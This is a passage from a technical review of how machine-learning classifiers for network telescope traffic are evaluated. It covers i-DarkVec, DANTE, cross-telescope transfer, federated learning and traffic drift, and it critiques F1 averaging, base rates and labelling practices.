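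The choice of average also affects comparisons between versions of the system. With the best definition of services instead of one service for all ports, the F1 score weighted by class size rose from 0.96 to 0.98, while the macro-averaged F1 score rose from 0.80 to 0.90. In a later paper, Gioacchini and colleagues warn in a footnote that weighted averages are biased for small classes when the data are very unbalanced.

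IP2VEC's 67% is well below the 90% of the program that always answers "Mirai", but this doesn't make IP2VEC useless. Its vote among neighbours can return "Unknown", which counts as an error for a labelled sender. The other program would also label all 14,272 unknown senders "Mirai", which would not lower its score.

### Senders without a label

The unknown senders make up 64% of the senders in the test and sent 87% of the packets. Gioacchini and colleagues reasonably left them out of the scores because they could not tell whether an answer was right. The 97% therefore describes only the senders behind the other 13% of the packets.

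The labels came from the Mirai fingerprint and published address lists, so a sender was labelled only if it ran a well-known family of malware or its owner had announced its address. Other botnets were left among the unknown senders, as were research scanners the team had not heard of, such as Shadowserver's. The 97% is therefore not evidence of how well i-DarkVec would recognise a new botnet.

An analyst hardly needs a classifier for the groups that the test covers, because the fingerprint or the published list already identifies them. The system is mainly useful for the unknown senders. For those, Gioacchini and colleagues published examples they had checked by hand, but no count of right and wrong answers.

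In a later graph study by the same group, Gioacchini and colleagues used traffic from December 2021, with 20 days for training and 11 for testing. They could label 34% of the senders, in 14 classes. Eleven classes came from the fingerprint and lists of known scanners, as before. The other three used a different kind of label, the honeypot classes of password guessers, spammers and exploiters.

The best graph model had a macro-averaged F1 of 0.80, and i-DarkVec had 0.77. The graph model averaged 0.92 on the eleven familiar classes but 0.40 on the three honeypot classes, so the overall score depends heavily on which kinds of label it includes. i-DarkVec's drop from 0.90 in March to 0.77 in December is not evidence that the method got worse over nine months, because the March test had no honeypot classes.

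Labels taken from address lists have a further weakness. Scanning organisations often use neighbouring addresses, so a model can score fairly well by learning which organisation uses which block. In their 2024 paper, Gioacchini and colleagues worked with a public telescope dataset of about 14,000 senders, of which 5,000 had labels in 13 classes, and again ignored the unknown senders when scoring. A classifier given only the /24 block of each sender's address reached a macro-averaged F1 of 0.70. This does not invalidate the better results, since statistics on ports and packet lengths alone reached 0.98. But researchers who include address blocks among the features should check how much of the score comes from them.

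The same paper compares its best score of 0.98 with 0.96 for DarkVec and describes both as macro-averaged F1. However, Gioacchini and colleagues gave 96% as DarkVec's accuracy in their 2021 abstract. If the 0.96 is that figure, the two scores are not directly comparable, because macro-averaged F1 is an average over classes and accuracy is an average over senders.

Telescope operators know that data quality is a problem. CAIDA's project *Curated AI-ready Network telescope datasets for Internet Security (CANIS)*, which runs from October 2025 to September 2028, is based on the view that the success of AI models on telescope data depends on the data's integrity and provenance.

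### What DANTE counted as a threat

DANTE groups senders by the ports they try. Cohen and colleagues write in their abstract that it discovered 1,177 "new emerging threats" in a year of Deutsche Telekom's traffic. This is a count of clusters that matched no earlier cluster, and because there was no ground truth, nobody established how many of them were threats.

The count mostly reflects the settings, which the team had chosen to produce about four new clusters a day. At that rate, the roughly 320 days covered by the three recordings would give about 1,280. The paper also reports 400 clusters for the first two recordings, including two that hold only noise, and 1,141 for the third recording, which overlaps the second by 36 days.

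Many of the other clusters were probably harmless too. In the third recording, 326 clusters consisted of senders that tried six or more ports, a category that, according to Cohen and colleagues, includes benign web scanners. DANTE may also have missed threats, because about 5.9 billion of the 7.6 billion packets in that recording went into the noise cluster, which collects everything too small or too unusual to form a group.

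The best evidence for DANTE is a single case. In March 2019 it raised an alert about a large group of senders that tried port 9527 and sometimes port 5555. Four days later, the press reported attacks on a vulnerability in internet-connected cameras that matched the pattern. Other cases were unresolved. For example, Cohen and colleagues suspected that a new router vulnerability was behind a group that tried ports 7547 and 7550, but no organisation had confirmed this or ruled it out when they published. A random sample would have been more informative because readers could have used it to estimate how many of the 1,177 clusters were real attacks. If 30 of 100 randomly chosen clusters had been attacks, the estimate would have been about 350.

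Cohen and colleagues also compared DANTE with an earlier method that finds sets of ports that occur together. On six weeks of data, the earlier method returned 1,819 sets of ports and DANTE returned 180 clusters. This shows that DANTE gives analysts less to read, but not that its clusters are more often correct.

Gioacchini and colleagues, who developed the competing system i-DarkVec, ran the only test of DANTE against labels. After failing to train DANTE on five days of traffic, they cut the data to one day. DANTE then labelled 47% of the senders correctly, against 64% for i-DarkVec. This is weak evidence against DANTE, because one day of traffic at a /24 telescope is very little data, and i-DarkVec's own accuracy fell from 97% to 64% with the smaller dataset. The labels also suit DANTE badly because they name organisations, and it is reasonable for DANTE to separate Censys machines that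 scan different ports.

### Newer tests

Presberger and colleagues tested their 2026 method, which combines contrastive learning with correlation clustering, more strictly. They kept some source addresses out of the training data and had the system cluster 10,000 sequences of traffic from those addresses. Half of the sequences came from known scanning networks. For every pair of labelled sequences, they checked whether the system had grouped the two together if they belonged to the same network and separated them if they did not.

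The weighted F1 score was 0.917 for the unfamiliar addresses and 0.913 for new sequences from addresses in the training data. It is encouraging that the score did not drop on unfamiliar addresses, because i-DarkVec cannot represent a sender that is missing from its training data.

The weighted score again owes a lot to the more common case. For the unfamiliar addresses, the system correctly separated 94.8% of the pairs that belonged apart and correctly joined 80.2% of those that belonged together, and its overall accuracy was 91.8%. If s is the share of pairs that belonged apart, then

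0.948 s + 0.802 (1 − s) = 0.918

which gives an s of about 0.79. A program that put every sequence into a cluster of its own would therefore get about 79% of the pairs right. For the pairs that belong together, F1 was 0.80. About one in five of the pairs that the system joined came from different scanning networks, and it split up about one in five of the pairs that belonged together.

Even the 0.80 may be somewhat too high. Two sequences from the same address are much easier to match (average similarity 0.89) than two from different addresses in the same scanning network (0.53). Presberger and colleagues excluded same-address pairs when they compared similarities, but they do not report excluding them from the clustering scores. All the data come from a single hour, and the researchers describe their results as exploratory and the labels as sparse and coarse.

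A system can also look for anomalous traffic instead of known groups. Ismail and colleagues cite one such detector, which Ismail, Dandan and King presented in 2025 as a lightweight machine-learning approach for telescopes. All traffic at a telescope is unsolicited, so a score for such a detector depends on who decides what counts as anomalous.

Ismail's *Network Telescope Dataset* contains a week of traffic from the Merit telescope in August 2024. At 554 gigabytes, it was too large to label by hand, so a script assigned the event labels. The published files contain those labels and packet details such as TCP flags, which mark the stages of a connection. If the script derived a label from the same details that a classifier later receives, the classifier only has to learn the script's rules. An accuracy of 99% would then mean that the classifier reproduces the script's labels well, including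 the script's mistakes.

### False alarms on a working network

Attacks are usually a tiny part of the traffic on a working network, so a detector's false-alarm rate, the share of legitimate flows it flags, matters more than the share of attacks it catches.

Suppose that one flow in 10,000 is part of an attack, and that a detector catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of legitimate flows. A million flows then contain 100 attacks and 999,900 legitimate flows. The detector catches 99 of the attacks and flags 9,999 of the legitimate flows, so only 99 of its 10,098 alarms are real, or about 1%. In general, if π is the share of attacks, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

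share of alarms that are real = d π / (d π + f (1 − π))

A better detection rate hardly helps. If the detector caught all 100 attacks, the share would still be about 1%. Only a much lower false-alarm rate makes a real difference:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per million flows | Attacks caught | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 99 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 99 | 9% |
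| 0.01% | 100 | 99 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 99 | 91% |

If half the flows in the test set were attacks, the same detector, with a 1% false-alarm rate, would be right in 99% of its alarms. High precision is therefore informative only if attacks make up about the same share of the test set as of the traffic on the network where the detector will run.

Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes a lot of legitimate traffic. A detector with a true rate of 0.01% has about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 30,000 legitimate flows. A tester would therefore need about 30,000 legitimate flows with no false alarms to be reasonably sure the rate is below 0.01%.

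No legitimate services operate on a telescope's addresses, according to Merit Network's *ORION Network Telescope Research Data Catalog* (2026), so a telescope cannot supply legitimate flows. The false-alarm rate, which is the number of flagged legitimate flows divided by the number of all legitimate flows, is therefore undefined on telescope traffic. A program that raised an alarm on every packet would produce no false alarms there, but on an office network it would flag every employee's traffic.

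Telescope data do allow researchers to measure one related error, mistaking a harmless research scanner for a bot, but high precision can hide it. In the i-DarkVec study, the port-share baseline had a precision of 97% on Mirai. With 7,351 Mirai-like senders, this means that it wrongly labelled about 230 other senders as Mirai. If all of these were among the test's 776 labelled scanners, the baseline mistook about three in ten of those scanners for bots. Precision stayed high only because Mirai was so common in the test. The error rate on scanners would not carry over to employees' computers, which exchange traffic with servers in both directions and look nothing like scanners.

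Cohen and colleagues describe Deutsche Telekom's telescope as a set of unused addresses in a network that also had active ones. The company could therefore have counted how many of the senders that DANTE flagged also had ordinary connections with its customers. None of the studies discussed here made such a comparison.

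## Tests across two networks

An organisation that sets up a telescope collects plenty of traffic but usually has no labels for it. It could borrow a classifier from a network that has them, if a classifier trained on one telescope works on another. Gioacchini and colleagues tested this in a 2024 study. They call the network with labels the provider and the network without labels the customer.

### Moving a classifier to another telescope

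Both networks had a /24 telescope, in different places and in different autonomous systems (the independently run networks that form the internet). The recordings cover 1 December 2022 to 11 January 2023. Each side trained i-DarkVec on its own traffic to get a vector for every sender. The provider then trained a neural network to label these vectors. A vote among neighbours would not have worked, because the customer has no labelled neighbours.

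The main test used traffic from 1 January 2023, when 14,907 senders sent at least five packets to the provider's telescope and 15,166 did so to the customer's. Of these, 11,052 were active at both. About 10,000 senders on each side had a label. Nine in ten were botnet machines, and the rest were spammers or belonged to one of eight scanning organisations, in classes of 18 to 289 senders. The researchers also labelled the customer's senders, but they did not give those labels to the provider's classifier. They divided all senders into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. They kept every shared sender in the same group on both sides, so the classifier was never tested on a sender whose label it had seen in training.

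The provider's classifier had a macro-averaged F1 of 0.00 when applied unchanged to the customer's vectors. A program that labelled every sender a botnet machine would have scored about 0.09.

### Why the score was zero

The zero looks like proof that the two telescopes receive completely different traffic, but it comes mostly from the way i-DarkVec creates its vectors. The Word2Vec predictions behind them depend only on dot products between vectors. If R is a rotation, then

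(R u) · (R v) = u · v

so rotating all the vectors together changes none of the predictions. Training has no reason to prefer one orientation, and the random starting weights largely determine which one it ends up with.

Suppose each vector had only two numbers. At the provider, botnet machines lie near (1, 0) and Censys machines near (0, 1), so the classifier learns to label a sender "botnet" when the first number is larger than the second. At the customer, training happened to produce the same layout rotated by 180 degrees, with botnet machines near (−1, 0) and Censys machines near (0, −1). The provider's rule gets every sender there wrong. Botnet machines still lie close together, though, so a customer with its own labels could classify them perfectly.

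Two models trained on the same recording from different starting weights should fail on each other's vectors in the same way, so the zero does not measure how much the traffic differs. Training the provider's model twice and swapping the classifiers would have shown how much of the failure is unrelated to the customer's traffic, but the researchers report no such control. They also don't report a classifier based on port shares, which would avoid the coordinate problem because "40% of packets to port 23" means the same on every network.

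### Two ways to adapt the vectors

Domain adaptation means adjusting a model built on one network so that it works on another. Gioacchini and colleagues tried two approaches, both relying on the shared senders, which they call anchors.

In alignment, the customer trains its own vectors, and a neural network called an aligner learns to convert them to the provider's coordinates. Training minimises the average over all anchors w of

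‖a(y_c(w)) − y_p(w)‖²

where y_c(w) is the anchor's vector at the customer, y_p(w) is its vector at the provider, and a is the aligner. A linear aligner can rotate, stretch and skew the space, while a non-linear one can also bend it.

In fine-tuning, the provider sends its trained vectors to the customer, which continues training them on one day of its own traffic. Shared senders start from their positions in the provider's space, and training places new senders near those that behave similarly.

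Either way, the provider classifies the adapted vectors and returns the results, so its labels stay private. The table gives the macro-averaged F1 on the customer's senders. In the last row, the customer has its own labels and doesn't need the provider.

| Method | Customer has 1 day of traffic | Customer has 32 days of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Linear alignment | 0.19 | 0.68 |
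| Non-linear alignment | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.92 | Not tested (uses 1 day only) |
| Customer's own labels | 0.81 | 0.95 |

With one day of data, linear alignment had an F1 of 0.98 on botnet machines but 0.04 on Shadowserver's scanners, so the two sets of vectors differ by more than a rotation. The remaining mismatch could come from chance in training or from real differences in traffic, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

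The fairest way to measure what is lost in moving between networks is to compare non-linear alignment with the customer's own labels when both use 32 days of traffic. The average F1 was 0.92 with alignment and 0.95 with the customer's labels. Spammers account for the whole gap, with an F1 of 0.46 after alignment and 0.85 with the customer's labels, while the other nine classes averaged 0.97 and 0.96 respectively. The provider had only 25 spammers to learn from, while the customer received traffic from 106.

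Fine-tuning worked better than using the customer's own labels when the customer had only one day of traffic. One day is too little to train good vectors from scratch, and fine-tuning starts from vectors already trained on the provider's 32 days of traffic.

### How much depends on shared senders

The 11,052 shared senders made up about 73% of the active senders at either telescope. Gioacchini and colleagues also tested random subsets of them as anchors. Fine-tuning reached an F1 of 0.92 only with the full set, and its score fell as the number of anchors shrank. Alignment declined less, scoring 0.8 or more with at least 30% of the anchors, about 3,300 senders.

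The researchers conclude that adaptation works even with few anchors. That is somewhat optimistic, since 3,300 senders were still 22% of all active senders. The random selection also kept the classes in their original proportions. Two telescopes that actually had fewer senders in common might share none from some small classes.

The large overlap also makes the test easier than it sounds. Of the customer's 10,042 labelled senders, 8,048 were active at the provider's telescope on the same day and had the same label there. Judging by the class counts, the customer could have reached a macro-averaged F1 of about 0.85 by looking up each address in the provider's list and leaving unmatched addresses unlabelled. The provider wants to keep its list private, so a lookup is not an option in this scenario, but 0.85 is a better baseline for the 0.92 than zero.

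The adapted models do more than recognise addresses. Only 5 of the 33 senders from Rapid7, a security company, were active at both telescopes that day, so looking up shared addresses would have scored 0.26 on that class, while fine-tuning scored 0.92. Some of the other 28 may already have had vectors at the provider from contacting it in December, but the classifier did not need them to be active at both telescopes on the day of the test.

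Gioacchini and colleagues repeated the experiment on each of the next ten days, and the scores hardly changed. Each day, both sides updated their vectors, the provider trained a new classifier, and the adaptation started afresh. The repetition makes it unlikely that 1 January was an unusually favourable day, but it doesn't show how long a classifier stays accurate without retraining.

### From honeypots to telescopes

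Gioacchini and colleagues also used a honeypot network as the provider and a telescope as the customer, because honeypots reveal more about their visitors than telescopes do. The honeypots, on a /24 at their university, recorded more than 18,000 active senders and supplied two new classes: brute-forcers, which had made more than ten login attempts, and exploiters, which had logged in and downloaded files.

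Fine-tuning gave a macro-averaged F1 of 0.86 and non-linear alignment 0.80, against 0.81 for a telescope that somehow had all the labels but trained its own vectors. The average hides weak results on the two new classes:

| Class | Telescope's own vectors | Non-linear alignment | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute-forcer | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Exploiter | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.47 |

Knowledge from the honeypots clearly helped, except where alignment lowered the exploiter score. But an F1 of 0.47 is too low for an operator to block exploiters automatically. The scores are also uncertain, because only about 20 known brute-forcers and 30 known exploiters contacted the telescope.

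In a further experiment, the customer clustered its senders, and the researchers counted how many were in explained clusters, meaning those where at least half of the members had the same label. With the telescope's own vectors, the count was 4,767. It rose to 6,176 with fine-tuning (about 30% more) and to 6,599 with non-linear alignment (about 38% more).

The 38% gain from alignment includes 803 senders in clusters the researchers call "suspicious", because several threat databases list them but nothing confirms what they do. The telescope's own vectors produced only 112 such senders. Without this category, the gain is 25% from alignment and 32% from fine-tuning. The count is also a weak measure of accuracy, since up to half of an explained cluster can lack the label that explains it.

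The paper shows clusters of brute-forcers with 764 members in all. If only about 20 known brute-forcers contacted the telescope, the half-of-members rule could cover at most 40 senders, so the others must have received the label in some other way, which the paper does not describe.

### Training one model on several telescopes

Telescope operators can also build a common model from the start. Federated learning lets them do so without sharing their packets. Each participant trains on its own data, and a central server averages the resulting models. Huang, Gioacchini and colleagues applied this to i-DarkVec in *Incremental Federated Host Embeddings for Network Telescopes Traffic Analysis* (2024). They used May 2021 data from the /24 telescope in Turin and from one /24 of a larger telescope in Brazil.

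Each day, both telescopes update their vectors and send them to the server. For a sender v, the server calculates

e(v) = Σ w_d e_d(v) / Σ w_d

where e_d(v) is the sender's vector at telescope d, w_d is the number of senders that telescope knows, and the sums run over the telescopes that have a vector for v. If telescope A knows 9,000 senders and has 0.2 at some position, and telescope B knows 3,000 and has 0.6, the average is 0.3. A sender known to only one telescope keeps its vector. Both telescopes continue the next day from the averaged vectors, which keeps their coordinates compatible.

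The macro-averaged F1 over 13 classes rose from 0.86 to 0.89 in Turin and from 0.83 to 0.90 in Brazil. Averaging gave the same scores as training one model on the combined sender sequences. The common model also covered 15% more senders for Turin and 12% more for Brazil, because a sender with too little traffic to get a vector at one telescope may send more to the other.

An earlier thesis, Huang's *Federated learning for network traffic analysis* (2023), found smaller gains on the same recordings. The score rose from 0.69 to 0.71 in Turin and from 0.67 to 0.71 in Brazil. For senders active on the last day, it rose from 0.76 to 0.77 in Turin and stayed at 0.83 in Brazil. The thesis scored 16 classes, some of them very small, which may explain its lower scores.

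A telescope's own history helps much more than federated learning with another telescope does. When Huang and colleagues trained on only the last day, without the 30 days before it, F1 was 0.56 in Turin and 0.59 in Brazil, and the number of labelled senders with a vector fell from about 13,000 to about 2,300 at each telescope. Federated learning raised the F1 scores only to 0.61 and 0.66.

Size matters too. A tiny telescope gains a lot from a larger partner: for a /27 or a /28, working with the Turin /24 raised F1 by more than 0.3. Several tiny telescopes gain little from each other. The researchers divided the Brazilian address space into blocks of different sizes and trained them together. Each row of the table covers 256 addresses in total:

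| Telescopes trained together | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| One /24 | 0.83 |
| Two /25 | 0.78 |
| Four /26 | 0.68 |
| Eight /27 | 0.54 |
| Sixteen /28 | 0.40 |

A telescope creates a vector only for senders that reach it at least five times in a day. When 256 addresses are split among 16 operators, most senders fall below that threshold at every operator, so no model learns a vector for them and averaging the models cannot supply one. Adding a very small partner can even lower a telescope's score slightly, as it did for the Turin telescope in Huang's thesis.

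The paper's abstract also claims savings in data, "from GBs to MBs". With the federated method, the Turin telescope would send 27.8 megabytes a day instead of a raw recording of about 5 gigabytes. But i-DarkVec needs only the order in which senders arrive, which takes 5.3 megabytes. Shortening the vectors from 200 numbers to 50 cuts the federated traffic to 7 megabytes, with an F1 of 0.88, but that is still more than i-DarkVec needs.

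Privacy is the better argument for federated learning, because the sequences reveal how much traffic a telescope receives and when. The researchers warn that a leak could help attackers locate the telescope and avoid it. With federated learning, each operator keeps its own sequences but still sends the server a list of the addresses that contacted its telescope.

### How much telescopes have in common

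All these methods depend on different telescopes receiving traffic from the same senders. Soro, Drago and colleagues (2019), in *Are Darknets All The Same?*, compared telescopes in the Netherlands, Brazil and Italy during January 2019. The Italian telescope consisted of three /24 blocks, and for most comparisons they took samples of the same size from the other two.

The busiest ports were similar in all three places, but the senders differed. The Dutch sample received scans from 4,269 addresses, the Brazilian from 27,105 and the Italian from 29,837. Soro and colleagues suspect that attackers know the Dutch block, which had never held real computers, and leave it out of their scans. The Italian addresses had served real users until recently, which may have made them more attractive to attackers. The researchers did not test either explanation.

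The Jaccard index measures such overlaps by dividing the number of senders that two telescopes share by the number that reached at least one of them, so it runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Soro and colleagues applied it, one port at a time, to the networks (autonomous systems) that scans come from. Samples from the Dutch telescope scored around 0.8 against each other, but mostly below 0.5 against Brazilian samples.

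Kempen and colleagues calculated the same index for the senders that reached their cloud telescope in April 2025. The table sets their averages beside figures calculated from the counts in the other studies:

| Pair | What is compared | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Provider and customer, January 2023 (Gioacchini and colleagues) | Senders with five or more packets in one day | 0.58 |
| Brazil and Italy, January 2019 (Soro and colleagues) | Source networks of scans, one month | 0.53 |
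| Two regions of one cloud company, April 2025 (Kempen and colleagues) | All senders, about two weeks | 0.35 |
| Turin and Brazil, May 2021 (Huang) | Active senders, one month | 0.30 |
| Two cloud companies in one region, April 2025 (Kempen and colleagues) | All senders, about two weeks | 0.29 |

The rows in the table are only roughly comparable because the studies counted different things over different periods. The two telescopes in the transfer experiment still had more in common than any other pair, although networks should overlap more easily than individual senders. Fine-tuning reached 0.92 only when it used every shared sender, so it would probably score lower on a pair with less overlap, such as Turin and Brazil.

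A larger telescope elsewhere can miss some senders that a local one sees. The Brazilian telescope in Huang's data was a /19, with 32 times as many addresses as the /24 in Turin, but about 53,000 of the 533,000 senders that reached Turin in May 2021 never appeared in Brazil. Size matters less for scans within one block. Soro and colleagues found that, over a week, a Dutch /25 saw about 60% of the source networks that reached the surrounding /19, which is 64 times larger. Backscatter is rarer, and the same coverage required a /23.

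In the cloud, which company owns the addresses matters more than where they are. Kempen and colleagues measured an index of 0.49 between Google's data centres in Frankfurt and Tel Aviv, but only 0.25 between Google's and Microsoft's data centres in Frankfurt. One exception is a Microsoft region in Korea, which received traffic from more than 30 times as many Chinese addresses as Microsoft's other regions did on average.

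The cloud telescope also attracted a different kind of scanner. Senders that visited only the cloud addresses most often tried several mail ports and ports 443 and 8443, which carry encrypted web traffic and administration pages. Telnet, the most common target at both conventional telescopes, ranked 20th. Among scanners from the 1,000 most active source networks, hosting companies accounted for 83% at the cloud telescope and 40% at the San Diego telescope. A classifier trained on San Diego traffic would have had far fewer examples of this kind of scanning.

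Kempen and colleagues had to adjust even a simple detection rule between networks. They kept the usual threshold of 25 different addresses for the San Diego telescope, but lowered it to 15 for the Dutch /16 and 10 for the cloud. At a threshold of 25, the cloud telescope would have identified 2,670 scanners that were also on a public blocklist, compared with 3,626 at 10.

*Cloud Watching* (Izhikevich, Tran and colleagues, 2023) compared traffic to honeypots at five cloud companies and two educational networks, Stanford and Merit, with traffic to Merit's telescope during the first week of July 2021. Attackers who target cloud services often avoid networks that have no legitimate services, so they often don't appear in telescope data. Scanners that target the educational networks are more likely to visit the telescope. A model that transfers well between two telescopes may therefore still do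 poorly on a cloud network, because some of the most relevant attackers are missing from both telescopes' data.

Izhikevich and colleagues also found that on some ports, at least 15% of the scan traffic used a different protocol from the one officially assigned to the port. A telescope that does not reply to connection attempts cannot detect this, so a model trained on its data may treat a port as evidence of a service that the scanner was not looking for.

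A model that learns from behaviour instead of addresses would not need the same senders to appear on both networks. According to *Universal Embedding Function for Traffic Classification via QUIC Domain Recognition Pretraining* (2025), most work on transferring traffic models uses vectors for individual connections, whereas the cross-network study uses vectors for senders. A function that calculates a vector from traffic can be copied to another network, where its vectors will use the same coordinate system.

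The contrastive model by Presberger and colleagues calculates its vectors in this way, and it grouped senders that were absent from training as accurately as those that were present. But it has been trained and tested only on the San Diego telescope, and its inputs include the destination address, split into its four numbers. All of that telescope's addresses come from the same original /8, so the first number never varied during training. On almost any other telescope, the first number would be one that did not appear in the training data.

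## What long observation shows about change

A classifier can lose accuracy even at the telescope where it was trained, because the traffic there changes over time. This drift takes three forms. Senders come and go, so the addresses in the training data stop appearing. Senders that stay change their behaviour, for example when a botnet starts to scan a new port. Labels become outdated, as when a scanning company gives up an address that remains on its published list.

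Different systems are sensitive to different forms of change. A classifier based on port shares copes with new Mirai machines as long as they probe the same ports as the old ones, but it fails if Mirai moves to other ports. i-DarkVec has no vector for a sender that arrives after training. Stale labels affect testing as well as training, because a model that correctly recognises the new user of an address is marked wrong.

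### New senders every day

The Turin telescope recorded traffic for 30 days in March 2021. It recorded about 40,000 senders on the first day, and the total passed 220,000 after ten days and reached 543,900 after 30. So in the last 20 days, an average of about 16,000 new senders appeared each day, more than a third of the roughly 43,000 that contacted the telescope on a given day. Many of these new senders don't matter to a classifier of attackers. Gioacchini and colleagues found that 36% of all senders sent only one packet all month, and they think these are mostly victims of attacks with forged addresses.

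Over the 20 days ending on 19 June 2021, Huang and colleagues found 52,418 senders with more than five packets a day at the same telescope, about 8,000 of them on an average day. Only 20% were active on three days or more. The daily counts add up to about 162,000, of which senders active on only one or two days can account for at most 84,000, so the other 10,500 or so senders must have been active for more than seven days on average. A small group of regular senders accounts for much of each day's traffic, alongside many that appear only briefly. Even at the end of the period, about 2,000 of each day's active senders were appearing for the first time.

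This turnover limits how many senders a model can describe. i-DarkVec, which requires at least ten packets per sender, covered about 35% as many senders with one day of traffic as with 30. With five days, it covered 82% of the labelled senders active on the last day.

These percentages depend on the packet threshold as well as on turnover. A sender that sends three packets a day reaches the threshold on the fourth day, although it was there from the start. Their window also ends on the day of the test, so they do not give the share of next month's senders that today's model would cover.

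### Which senders stay

Senders known to be benign stay much longer than the others. Jananthan, Kepner and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping of Internet "Coastlines" via Large Scale Anonymized Network Source Correlations*, used data from the San Diego telescope and from GreyNoise, a company whose honeypots converse with scanners and classify them. They measured how much the set of senders at one time overlaps with the set at a time t later. The overlap follows the curve

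β / (β + t^α)

which falls to half its initial value at t = β^(1/α). This half-time was hours to days for most traffic, but years for benign senders. GreyNoise's data covered only one year, so the figure for benign senders is an extrapolation.

For malicious senders, α was about 0.74, so the overlap falls quickly at first and then slowly. After eight half-times it is still 1 / (1 + 8^0.74), or about 18%, compared with 0.4% under exponential decay. Some bots therefore come back long after most of the others have gone.

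*Temporal Correlation of Internet Observatories and Outposts* (2022), an earlier comparison of the same two networks, found slower change. Over six months, GreyNoise also detected 70% of the telescope's busiest senders at any given time, and this population changed gradually over months. The shorter half-times at the telescope may be partly due to sampling, since each sample lasted only a few minutes and would miss a sender that had paused.

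In a Politecnico di Milano study of telescope traffic from June to November 2025, the most common target ports stayed the same for months, but the busiest senders kept changing. The Jaccard index between the top senders of different periods often fell below 0.15. At 0.15, two lists of 100 senders share about 26. The study concludes that fixed blocklists are largely ineffective against automated threats. That is probably right for bots, although the index somewhat overstates the turnover, because a sender that slips from 90th to 110th place counts as gone.

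Fixed lists work much better for research and commercial scanners. Koursiounis (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Scanned*, a thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared two months of telescope traffic, each with about 10 billion packets:

| | June 2023 | February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Known scanning organisations | 44 | 40 |
| Their share of senders | 0.36% | 0.62% |
| Their share of traffic | 51.31% | 50.86% |
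| Share of senders with a Mirai fingerprint | 48.2% | Just under 20% |
| Share of traffic from the busiest 1% of senders | 97.38% | 96.65% |

Known scanners sent half of the traffic in both months, and seven to ten organisations sent most of that half. Filtering out their addresses would remove much of the traffic an analyst sees but few attackers.

The drop in Mirai senders makes a classifier's Mirai labels less reliable even if every Mirai machine behaves as before. Suppose a classifier finds 98% of Mirai machines and mislabels 3% of other senders as Mirai. When 48% of senders are Mirai machines, 97% of its Mirai labels are correct. When 20% are, 89% of those labels are correct. Two months are too few to establish a trend, and Koursiounis describes the 2023 figure as a burst.

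Between 60% and 65% of the address blocks that sent traffic did so in both months, so a sender's block may remain informative for longer than its exact address.

### Labels that go out of date

The address lists and packet fingerprints behind most telescope labels need maintenance. Around 40% of the traffic in each of Koursiounis's two months carried the signature of ZMap, an open-source program that can scan the whole internet. *Ten Years of ZMap* (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2024) reports that the way ZMap builds its packets has changed since its release in 2013. A rule written for one version may miss another, and senders using that other version would then move from the class "ZMap" to "unknown" even though they were still scanning for the same things.

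The same problem affects the Mirai count. Koursiounis counted the original malware's fingerprint, so the count would miss variants without it. Some of the fall from 48% to under 20% could be due to such variants, though the end of the burst is the simpler explanation.

### Twenty years at one telescope

The Merit telescope is one of the longest-operating in the United States, and Ismail and colleagues processed its archive from October 2005 to June 2025. Traffic rose over the period, with the compressed file for one hour averaging about 2 gigabytes from 2006 to 2019 and 5 gigabytes from 2020 on. The number of packets grew faster than the number of bytes, so the average packet shrank, to 60–70 bytes, which fits an increase in scanning.

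The size of the increase is uncertain because the telescope shrank in 2018. Ismail and colleagues describe the change from a /8 to about 500,000 addresses as a 60% reduction, but a full /8 has 16.8 million addresses, so the reduction would be 97%. Traffic per address rose roughly sixfold if the 60% figure is right, or nearly ninetyfold if the telescope used a whole /8 until 2018. *Have you SYN me?*, by Griffioen, Koursiounis and colleagues, reports a 30-fold increase in scanning at another telescope between 2015 and 2024.

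The archive is also missing 28,549 hourly files, about one in six. Ismail and colleagues place 28% of the missing files in 2012, which works out at roughly 90% of that year's hours. A model trained on the archive would have almost no data for 2012, and an apparent drop in activity that year would not be evidence of a real one.

Ismail and colleagues also counted peaks in traffic and found twice as many from 2020 on. They defined a peak as a value at least 5% above the dataset's average. If that average covers all the years, the doubling is weak evidence that bursts became more frequent, because a general rise in traffic would also produce more peaks in later years.

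A telescope's addresses can also become better known over time. Kempen and colleagues note that the research community has long known which addresses the San Diego telescope uses, and they added a recently built Dutch telescope to their study partly for contrast. Over two decades, an apparent change in scanning could come from a change in how many scanners skip the telescope.

Still, scanning itself has changed a lot. Griffioen and colleagues write that each earlier study of port scanning found drastic changes from the study before it.

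### Detecting a change in structure

Telescope operators want to know when the overall pattern changes, but hundreds of thousands of senders a day are too many to check by hand. In *Zooming Into the Darknet*, Kallitsis and colleagues grouped each day's senders into clusters and measured how far the clusters had moved since the day before. The work later appeared in a journal as *Detecting and Interpreting Changes in Scanning Behavior in Large Network Telescopes* (Kallitsis, Prajapati and colleagues, 2022).

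Their measure is the Earth Mover's Distance. It treats each cluster as a pile of earth whose size is the cluster's share of the senders and whose position is the cluster's centre. The distance between two days is the least work it takes to turn one set of piles into the other:

minimum of Σ f_ij d_ij

Here f_ij is the amount of earth moved from pile i of the first day to pile j of the second, and d_ij is the distance between the two piles. All the earth from the first day must end up in the second day's piles.

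Suppose 60% of yesterday's senders scanned Telnet and 40% scanned web ports. Today each group has 40% of senders, and the other 20% are in a new cluster at a distance of 5 from the Telnet cluster. The optimal solution moves 20% of the senders from the Telnet cluster to the new one, so the distance between the days is 0.2 × 5 = 1. If the new cluster were almost the same as the Telnet cluster, at a distance of 0.5, the distance between the days would be only 0.1. An unusually large value points to a structural change, and the flows f_ij show which clusters are responsible.

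The distance depends on behaviour, not addresses, so it would be zero if every bot were replaced overnight by another that scanned in the same way. This is useful because ordinary turnover does not trigger an alarm. However, comparing consecutive days can miss slow drift. A botnet that shifted 1% of its activity to a new port every day would look nearly unchanged from one day to the next, even though its activity would be very different after three months.

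### Is today's cluster new?

An analyst who has already explained yesterday's clusters wants to see only the new ones today. Huang and colleagues do this with dynamic cluster analysis, which compares the members of clusters on different days. The overlap of an old cluster X with a new cluster Y is

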